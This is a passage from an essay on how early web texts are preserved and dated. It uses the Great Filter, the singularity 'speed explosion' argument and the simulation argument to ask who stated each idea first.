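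AI models assigned most of the labels in that study. A human who checked 57 pages blind agreed with the models on 47, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, the drop is large enough to justify caution about older results. Jones and colleagues had also fetched live pages with a program that does not run scripts, so some of the drift they found may have been error pages or empty frames.

### Who kept the copies

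Because so few early pages were archived promptly, later readers depend heavily on mirrors, which are copies of a page on other people's sites. Copyright normally prevents people from republishing a whole essay without permission, but Vinge and Yudkowsky granted permission in advance, which made their essays easier to mirror.

Vinge allowed people to copy his 1993 essay for noncommercial purposes if they copied all of it, including the permission notice. Yudkowsky required anyone copying "Singularity Analysis" to keep all the text, mark and attribute every change or addition, and link to the original page. He did not exclude commercial use.

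Yudkowsky updated "Algernon's Law" without marking what he changed, though he held people who copied his pages to a stricter standard. His conditions for copying make a mirror better evidence because, if the copier followed them, it preserves the complete text of the page as it stood on a particular day. The required link to the original is less dependable, since it stops working when the original moves.

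Mirrors usually preserve old versions by accident. Someone copies a page as it is that day and may never look at it again, which is probably how Version 1.1 of Bostrom's paper survived after he rewrote it. A mirrored copy is hard to date reliably. The only date readers of Version 1.1 have is the one at the top of the text, and they must trust the mirror site's owner not to have altered anything.

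The Extropians list archive has dates that the essayists did not control, but it contains only fragments of their essays. Many of these survive because people quoted them when answering a message or a page. When O'Regan wrote to Yudkowsky in June 1999, he included a paragraph from "Coding a Transhuman AI" about David Marr's work on vision. Yudkowsky replaced that edition in May 2000, so the message is a dated record of part of the old text.

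Web archives can supply a page's full text and an independent date for it. Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive in 1996 (*Pew Research on Link Rot*, 2024). Its Wayback Machine, which opened to the public in 2001, lets readers choose among captures of a page by date.

This came too late to record how Hanson rewrote "The Great Filter" in August 1996. Even a weekly crawler would have caught only two or three versions of the text that month. Jones and colleagues found no reliable capture for about 88 per cent of the references in articles from 1997. That share fell to 58 per cent in 2004, the best year, but rose to about 70 per cent by 2012.

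The Wayback Machine files captures under the address a page had at the time. If a page moves, its captures are split between the old and new addresses, and a reader who knows only the new one may conclude that the early captures do not exist. To look for the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", for example, a reader needs the old Tezcat address.

In April 2026 the Internet Archive published a check of its holdings against 5.4 million addresses from the research behind *When Online Content Disappears*.

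| State of the page | Captured | Not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Still online | 56% | 18% |
| Dead | 16% | 10% |

One address in ten had disappeared without a copy in the Wayback Machine, and nearly one in five would do so if its site closed. Older pages did worse, as 38 per cent of a general sample from 2013 were dead and the archive had captured fewer than half of those. The results for the most recent years look better than they should because the archive has imported data from Common Crawl, which was also the source of the sample. Smaller web archives may hold some of the missing pages.

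The Internet Archive attributes its current gaps to limited resources, late discovery of new pages, logins, paywalls, heavy use of JavaScript and sites that block bots. The essays of the 1990s had few of these barriers because they were mostly text, free to read and simple to copy. A crawler only had to find them before their authors changed them.

Authors who cite a page can now ask the Internet Archive to save it through Save Page Now, instead of waiting for a crawler. This was not possible in 2005, according to *Going, Going, Still There*, an article from that year about the archiving service WebCite. Zittrain and colleagues described another service, Perma.cc, which saves a page at the request of an author or journal editor and returns a permanent link to print beside the original address. They wanted libraries around the world to hold the copies, because an archiving service's links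 stop working if it closes.

Jones and colleagues also recommended saving a page when citing it and giving readers access to both the live page and the saved copy. If the people who discussed "The Great Filter" in August 1996 had been able to do this, each would have preserved the version they were criticising. A scholar who cites the paper today can best make up for this by giving both dates printed on the page, 1996 and 1998, the day they read it, and the address of a newly saved copy.

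## Establishing who said it first

Priority is recognition as the first person to state an idea. The right version of a page shows a scholar what its author wrote, but establishing priority also requires knowing when the author wrote it and whether anyone else had stated the idea earlier.

### Merton on priority

In a 1957 address, "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", the sociologist Robert Merton explained why scientists care so much about being first. Once they publish their results, anyone can use them, and the scientists keep only the recognition that their peers award for originality. Merton therefore did not attribute priority disputes to vanity. He pointed out that modest people fought them too, and that friends often argued on behalf of a discoverer who stayed out of the dispute.

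*Merton’s sociology of science* (2009) quotes Merton as writing that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people made similar discoveries independently. Some were almost simultaneous, while in others the second person was years behind and had never heard of the first. Merton thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. If so, coming second is not evidence of copying.

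A writer's sincere feeling of having thought of an idea is also weak evidence that the idea was original. The philosopher David Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s. "Like many, I had the phenomenology of having thought up the idea myself," Chalmers (2012) wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He added that others had probably influenced him, since he had already come across the idea in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*.

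Many journals print the date they received a manuscript, which helps to establish who said something first. The author cannot backdate it, and does not lose priority because a referee is slow. But authors revise papers after submitting them, so a sentence in the published article may be newer than that date. Some journals also print the date of the revised manuscript.

### What can date a web page

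Nobody receives a web page on an editor's behalf, so historians have to use other evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The author's stated date | When the author claims to have written or revised the text | Whether the claim is true, and which sentences it covers |
| A list message that mentions the page | The page existed by then | What the page contained |
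| A list message that quotes the page | Those sentences existed by then | The rest of the text |
| A capture | The captured text was online by then | How much earlier the author wrote it |
| A dated citation by someone else | The citing author knew of the work by then | Which version that person had read |

Apart from the author's own date, each of these gives only a latest possible date. For example, the University of North Texas library's web archive has a copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* with the date 12 September 2014 in its address. The copy proves that by that day the article credited Vinge with popularising the term, but an editor could have written the sentence the day before or years earlier. A page with no early capture may also be old, since crawlers missed most of the early web.

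On 20 August 1996 Hanson sent a message apologizing for changing the page "The Great Filter" so often, which shows that the page existed but doesn't quote it. On 22 August he posted an excerpt. Three hours later Bostrom quoted a sentence that also appears in the excerpt, with the same slip, "they why" for "then why", so he must have copied it electronically. Bostrom had no claim of his own to priority to protect.

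The date in a message header normally comes from the sender's computer, whose clock may be wrong. Replies make large errors in the date easy to spot. Every subscriber also received a copy, so nobody could quietly rewrite a message afterwards. But headers can lose information, and the one on Bostrom's message now has a date but no sender.

Sometimes a citation is the main evidence that someone said something. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) credited Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. He added in a footnote that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had described a conversation in which John von Neumann used the word in a related way. Ulam published his account in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. The word was therefore in print, in something close to its later sense, 25 years before Vinge's article, though von Neumann's exact words and the date of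 the conversation remain uncertain.

### The Great Filter

Hanson began his paper by crediting Fermi, Dyson, Hart, Tipler and others with drawing attention to the need to explain the silence of the universe, and he took the phrase "The Great Silence" from Brin. The astrophysicist Michael Hart had argued in 1975 that other civilisations in our galaxy would probably have reached Earth by now, so there are probably none. In 1983 David Brin, who later took part in the Vinge discussion, surveyed the explanations proposed for the silence. Both articles appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*.

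Hanson coined the name "Great Filter" and combined these explanations. People had usually treated "life is rare" and "civilisations destroy themselves" as rival answers. Hanson treated them as two places where the same improbability could lie, so that evidence against one is evidence for the other. Hart could draw his conclusion about how many civilisations exist now without considering humanity's prospects, whereas Hanson used the same lack of evidence for other civilisations to estimate the danger ahead.

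The parts of Hanson's argument appear on different dates in the surviving messages. The abstract he sent to the list on 9 August 1996 linked an easy past to a bleak future. The name was in use by 15 August, when he answered Twirlip of Greymist under the subject line "Re: The Great Filter". The argument that the timing of evolutionary steps is weak evidence of their difficulty first appears in the excerpt of 22 August.

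The argument is usually cited as dating from 1998, so if somebody else had published it in 1997, a reader who trusted that date would have credited the wrong person with making it first. The messages could have corrected the mistake, but nobody seems to have needed them, because no serious rival has claimed the idea.

Hanson's page received the kind of credit a journal article would, including a footnote in Bostrom's *Where Are They?*. The name "Great Filter" probably helped, because Hanson coined it and a reader who searches for it will soon find his paper. An inference without a name is much easier to repeat without citing its source.

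### The speed argument

Yudkowsky's halving series had a precedent in a journal article. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of AI research, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science. It appeared in *Human Systems Management* in June 1985, eleven years before "Staring into the Singularity".

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as researchers and setting the human community at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machine researchers. An *R* of 1 would pay for machines equal to the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff assumed that

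dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

The first equation means that the community grows faster as machines get cheaper. The second means that computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the size of the community. If there were only human researchers, *c* would stay at 1 and *x* would double every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

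Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time whenever *R* is positive. With *R* at 0.1, this takes about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens it to less than five, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to a little over 21.

To find a starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community, at a cost of 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. With spending of ten million dollars a year from then on, his equations reach infinity in about 2036. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

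Yudkowsky's version has no budget. His researchers do not become more numerous but think faster, because they run on the chips they design. Solomonoff's equations can be adapted to show this by dropping the first one and setting *c* equal to *x*, so that research speeds up exactly as much as the chips do and nobody has to buy more machines. The remaining equation then becomes

d(ln x)/dt = A × x,

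which reaches infinity after 1/*A* years. With a doubling time of two years instead of four, that is 2.9 years, the same as in the continuous version of the argument that Yudkowsky gave in 2008.

Both arguments describe a feedback loop in which better hardware produces more research, which produces better hardware. Solomonoff clearly has priority over Yudkowsky for describing this loop and for showing that it can reach infinity in a finite time. He also worked it out more fully, with a cost, a rate of spending and a warning about the result. His equations do not include the idea that the researchers' own time speeds up. If Yudkowsky had not read Solomonoff's article, this is the kind of case Merton described, in which a later person rediscovers part of an earlier result.

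In 2010, Chalmers called the argument a "speed explosion". He credited Solomonoff with setting it out and Yudkowsky with "a succinct version", which distinguishes the original argument from a good later statement of it. But the label fits Yudkowsky's version better than Solomonoff's. Chalmers mentioned in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, but in Solomonoff's equations that growing community drives the acceleration. Yudkowsky may deserve more credit for the speed version than Chalmers gave him.

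Chalmers also combined the speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. He imagined machines that take two subjective years to produce successors twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Within four calendar years there would be infinitely many generations, so both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level. In 2010 he cited Yudkowsky for an argument that Solomonoff had largely anticipated, but gave no source for the combination. Two years later he recalled first seeing it on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. His recollection is evidence that the combination was online then, though a fifteen-year-old memory is weaker evidence than a message from the time.

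Chalmers called the essay "Staring at the Singularity" instead of "Staring into the Singularity" in both the journal version of his paper and the 2016 reprint. He also wrote that Yudkowsky (1996) predicted a singularity by 2021, but in the copy that Papworth quoted, 2021 is only the year when computers match the brain. Chalmers's date of 1996 is correct for the essay's first appearance, but that does not show that the 1996 version contained the forecast he attributed to it.

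Later lists of who had discussed the subject included Solomonoff but left out Yudkowsky's essay. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed Solomonoff's 1985 article and Vinge's 1993 essay, but the earliest work by Yudkowsky they listed was from 2008. They can hardly have overlooked him, because they worked at the institute he had helped found. The philosopher David Thorstad listed Good, Solomonoff and Stuart Russell as founding figures in AI who had defended the singularity hypothesis.

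Yudkowsky had given people a good reason to leave the essay out. Chalmers noted that the web page was by then marked "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its estimate or its argument from hardware trends. Muehlhauser and Salamon may have preferred a work he still stood by. That is sensible when a scholar wants an author's best argument, but it hides the earlier date from readers tracing the idea's origin.

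### The simulation argument

The third case concerns the idea that we probably live in a simulation, because simulated worlds would greatly outnumber real ones. Moravec stated it in an October 1995 interview with *Wired*. He expected robots to re-create our world many times, while the original could exist only once, so he concluded that we are more likely to be in one of the copies.

Yudkowsky made a similar remark in "Singularity Analysis", which lists reasons why human life might continue beside superintelligence. The sixth reason is that our world is a computer simulation, perhaps one that mortals run to find out whether transhumans can be trusted. He rated this "slightly plausible", but added that some readers might raise it to "low probability" for statistical reasons, because each simulator would run many simulations, so a randomly chosen mind would be more likely to be in one.

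This contains the essential counting step, but Yudkowsky did not explain why it should raise the probability so little. If there are enough simulations, nearly all minds are in them. The probability can stay low only if hardly anyone runs simulations, or if it should not be inferred from these numbers.

Bostrom addressed those questions in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our level that go on to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and *N* the average number of simulations that each of those civilisations runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all such people who are simulated is

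pN / (pN + 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations and that each of these runs a million. Then *pN* is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. If only one in a million runs any, and each of those runs a thousand, about 0.1 per cent of people are simulated.

Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to make *N* enormous. He split *p* into two parts, because a civilisation has to survive long enough to acquire that power and then has to want to run the simulations. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost none of the survivors are interested, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. His stated assumptions were that a simulated brain can be conscious, and that people with no evidence about whether they are simulated should match their confidence to the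 proportion of people who are.

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than Moravec's because he did not claim that we probably live in a simulation. But someone who rejects that claim has to deny one of his assumptions or accept one of the other two possibilities. Bostrom showed which further claims are needed to draw a conclusion from the central idea, which Moravec and Yudkowsky had already stated.

Chalmers credited Bostrom by name, referring to "Bostrom's simulation argument" when he discussed a commentary by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz had reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened, and that we are simulations made by superintelligent beings. He added that these beings would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that such beings would run most of their simulations unobserved and collect statistics at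 the end, and might be able to prevent anything dangerous from leaking out.

Prinz's second step also has a predecessor in Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky wrote that in a simulated world "a Singularity might not be permitted", with the result that the simulation ends. He did not develop the point, and Prinz may well have reached it independently.

The date of Yudkowsky's remark is uncertain. His September 1998 announcement of "Singularity Analysis" does not include the item on simulations, which survives in a mirror whose only date is a copyright line. In the mirrored text, Yudkowsky describes "Coding a Transhuman AI" as a "200K-tome", which fits its length that September much better than its length the following July. This suggests that the copy is early, unless he later updated the page without changing that sentence. The exact month does not affect who was first, because Moravec's interview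 came almost three years earlier.

### Should a web text count as much as a journal article?

Some critics think that work outside journals should earn less standing. Weird Things' *the daily galaxy embraces the singuarity* (2010) objected that Vinge, whom another site had called an AI pioneer, seemed to have no peer-reviewed papers on AI. It argued that scientists are judged by their publications and citations. That is a reasonable objection to the title "pioneer", but it does not affect priority, because someone without papers can still be the first to state an idea.

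A better reason for caution is that web authors control the evidence for their own claims. They can rewrite a vague sentence after someone else has made the idea precise, and leave the old date at the top. Nobody has to check whether they cited earlier work. Posting also takes so little effort that a writer could list dozens of possibilities and later claim credit for whichever one became important. If every item earned as much credit as a worked-out theory, people would have little reason to do the harder work of arguing for a theory.

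Defenders of web texts can reply that publishing an idea in a journal does not make it less speculative. Solomonoff's forecast, like Yudkowsky's, rests on guesses about costs and research productivity. He published it in a management journal and gave a post office box as his address. After the final corrections were in, he could no longer change his estimates, so he left them in print and added two "afterthoughts". He now suspected that his cost for brain-equivalent hardware was too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He also thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, the size of machine needed to match the community of computer scientists.

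Web authors can also credit earlier writers without an editor requiring it, as Hanson did. Scholars who cite only journals give a false picture of where ideas came from. Chalmers wrote that discussion of the singularity had largely taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books, and called academic resistance to the subject "a shame". He acknowledged that others, especially in those circles, had discussed his main themes many times before. This acknowledgement is generous, but too general for readers to tell from it who deserves credit for which idea.

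The objection about control of the evidence justifies asking for independent dates, but not ignoring web pages. Hanson can provide such a date for the central inference of "The Great Filter". Yudkowsky can provide one for the substance of the speed argument, which he and Finney discussed on the list in November 1996, but not for every sentence that Chalmers quoted. Where the date is sound, a web author should get as much credit for being first as any other author. Credit for the argument is separate, and Bostrom earned more of it for his 2003 article than Yudkowsky could for a few sentences, regardless of where either published.

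Wikipedia applies a stricter rule because its editors have to decide whether readers can rely on a source. They generally may not cite self-published work unless it is by an established expert whom independent publishers have already published in the same field. They may also, within limits, cite people's own pages for statements about those people. An editor could therefore reject "Staring into the Singularity" as evidence that computers will become infinitely fast but accept it as evidence that Yudkowsky once argued they would.
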